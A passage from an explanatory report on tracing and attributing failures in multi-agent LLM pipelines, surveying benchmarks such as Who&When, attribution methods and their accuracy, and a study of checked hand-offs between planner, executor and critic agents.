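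A company that relies on gates alone loses most of the explanation of how a change came about. A gate with a test for late retries would have blocked the 24-hour limit, whichever agent had introduced it, and that helps customers more than a graph of the limit's origin. But if the gate had no such test, an auditor would see that every check had passed and find no trace of the planner. The company also couldn't tell which earlier changes a malicious tool had touched, because the gates didn't check the tools. For the payment service, gates on the three parts of PAY-31 and a saved copy of every hand-off would meet most of the need for both prevention and explanation, with little overhead. Full traces make more sense where agents use outside tools or hold powerful credentials.

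### Can anyone find the step that went wrong?

A full log of a failed run should make it possible to find the mistake that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this. It has 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed to answer general research questions. The models have to find the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these errors by hand and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

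The team tried three methods with GPT-4o. Showing it the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the step.

Identifying the agent at fault is easier than finding the step where it went wrong, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.77% of the logs from a hand-built system but the right step in only 6.90%. An engineer who relied on its answers would often correct the right agent based on the wrong step.

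Results have improved a lot since then. *FALAT* (2026) found the right step in 46.0% of the logs from automatically generated systems, but only 29.1% of those from the hand-built one. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0% overall, and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7%. Both identified the right agent 72.3% of the time.

Deng and colleagues' method first maps which earlier results each step used. It then looks for suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map and asks a model which mistake was decisive. In one log, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked a film in the table, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the decisive mistake. Part of the progress comes from newer models, since one of the simple methods from 2025 reached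 31.5% with the same model.

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a successor to the benchmark, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs with injected errors. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time, and a model shown the whole log found it 69.7% of the time. On the original benchmark, the same model given the whole log scored 17.9%. Planted errors are probably easier to spot, so the lower figures are a better guide to real failures.

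Other methods use the structure of the log instead of a model's judgement. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026), which is unrelated to Cursor's similarly named format, links each action to the agent's previous one, the messages it received and the data it used. It starts where the error became visible, follows the links back to collect all possible causes, and ranks them by features such as their position. It ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 invented failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, and took about a tenth of a second per log.

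Position alone scored 87.3%, however, and Wang had planted 60% of the faults in the second or third step. Wang argues that early decisions shape everything after them, and the shop's plan is an example. But the test can't show how well the method would work where faults are spread differently. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) proposes a more detailed graph that separates odd behaviour from errors and errors from failures, and estimates how much repairing each error would help.

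Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the opposite pattern in customer-service tasks. A rule that always blames the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up or stopped too early, and by convention, an omission is labeled near the end of the run. The researchers also replayed the runs to look for a step after which the agent could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures.

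The shop has one fault of each kind. An auditor can test whether the 24-hour limit came from the sentence in the plan by removing that sentence and running the builder again. Because the builder's output varies, the test needs several runs with the sentence and several without it. The failure to handle simultaneous requests can't be traced to one step, because the planner, the builder, the tester and the reviewer could each have thought of the case and none did. It is more useful to ask which of them should have been responsible for the case than which of them caused the failure.

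### Checking the work at every hand-off

Tracing a fault is much easier if each agent leaves a result that someone can mark right or wrong. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) applies this to a planner that proposes an answer, an executor that works on it and a critic that revises it. The agents answered 673 multiple-choice questions on logic, school exams and programming. Barrak combined three models in eight ways and compared a simple pipeline with one that had structured hand-offs, in which software checked each answer and passed it on in a fixed format.

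The structured version did better in 17 of the 24 comparisons, worse in five and the same in two. Changes ranged from a loss of 2.28 percentage points to a gain of 36.22, but the median gain was under two points. The large gains were mostly on the programming questions, where the simple pipeline's score depended almost entirely on the last model. When two Gemini agents passed their work to a GPT-4o critic, the final answer was right 72% of the time, although Gemini alone scored 99%, evidently because the critic was overwriting good answers. With structured hand-offs, the same three agents scored 98%.

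Barrak counted a "repair" when an agent corrected a wrong answer from the stage before, and a "harm" when it spoiled a right one:

| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These appear to be shares of all answers, so they don't show what proportion of the errors an agent fixed. Every model fixed more answers than it spoiled, but Claude as a critic spoiled almost two for every three it fixed. A company could measure the same two rates for its own reviewer agent before letting it change code.

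Barrak concludes that most failures start with the planner. That follows partly from the scoring rule, which attributes a failure to the planner whenever its answer was wrong and was not corrected. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fixed format from that of the checks. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and were roughly eight to ten times slower. Barrak names Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the method description but Claude Sonnet 4 in the results, so it is unclear which model produced those figures.

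Code has no answer key, but an auditor can compare the shop's PAY-31 with the plan, the code, the tests and the review in turn. The limit first appears in the plan. The builder and the reviewer could each have corrected it, and their logs would show whether either of them had PAY-31 in its context at the time.
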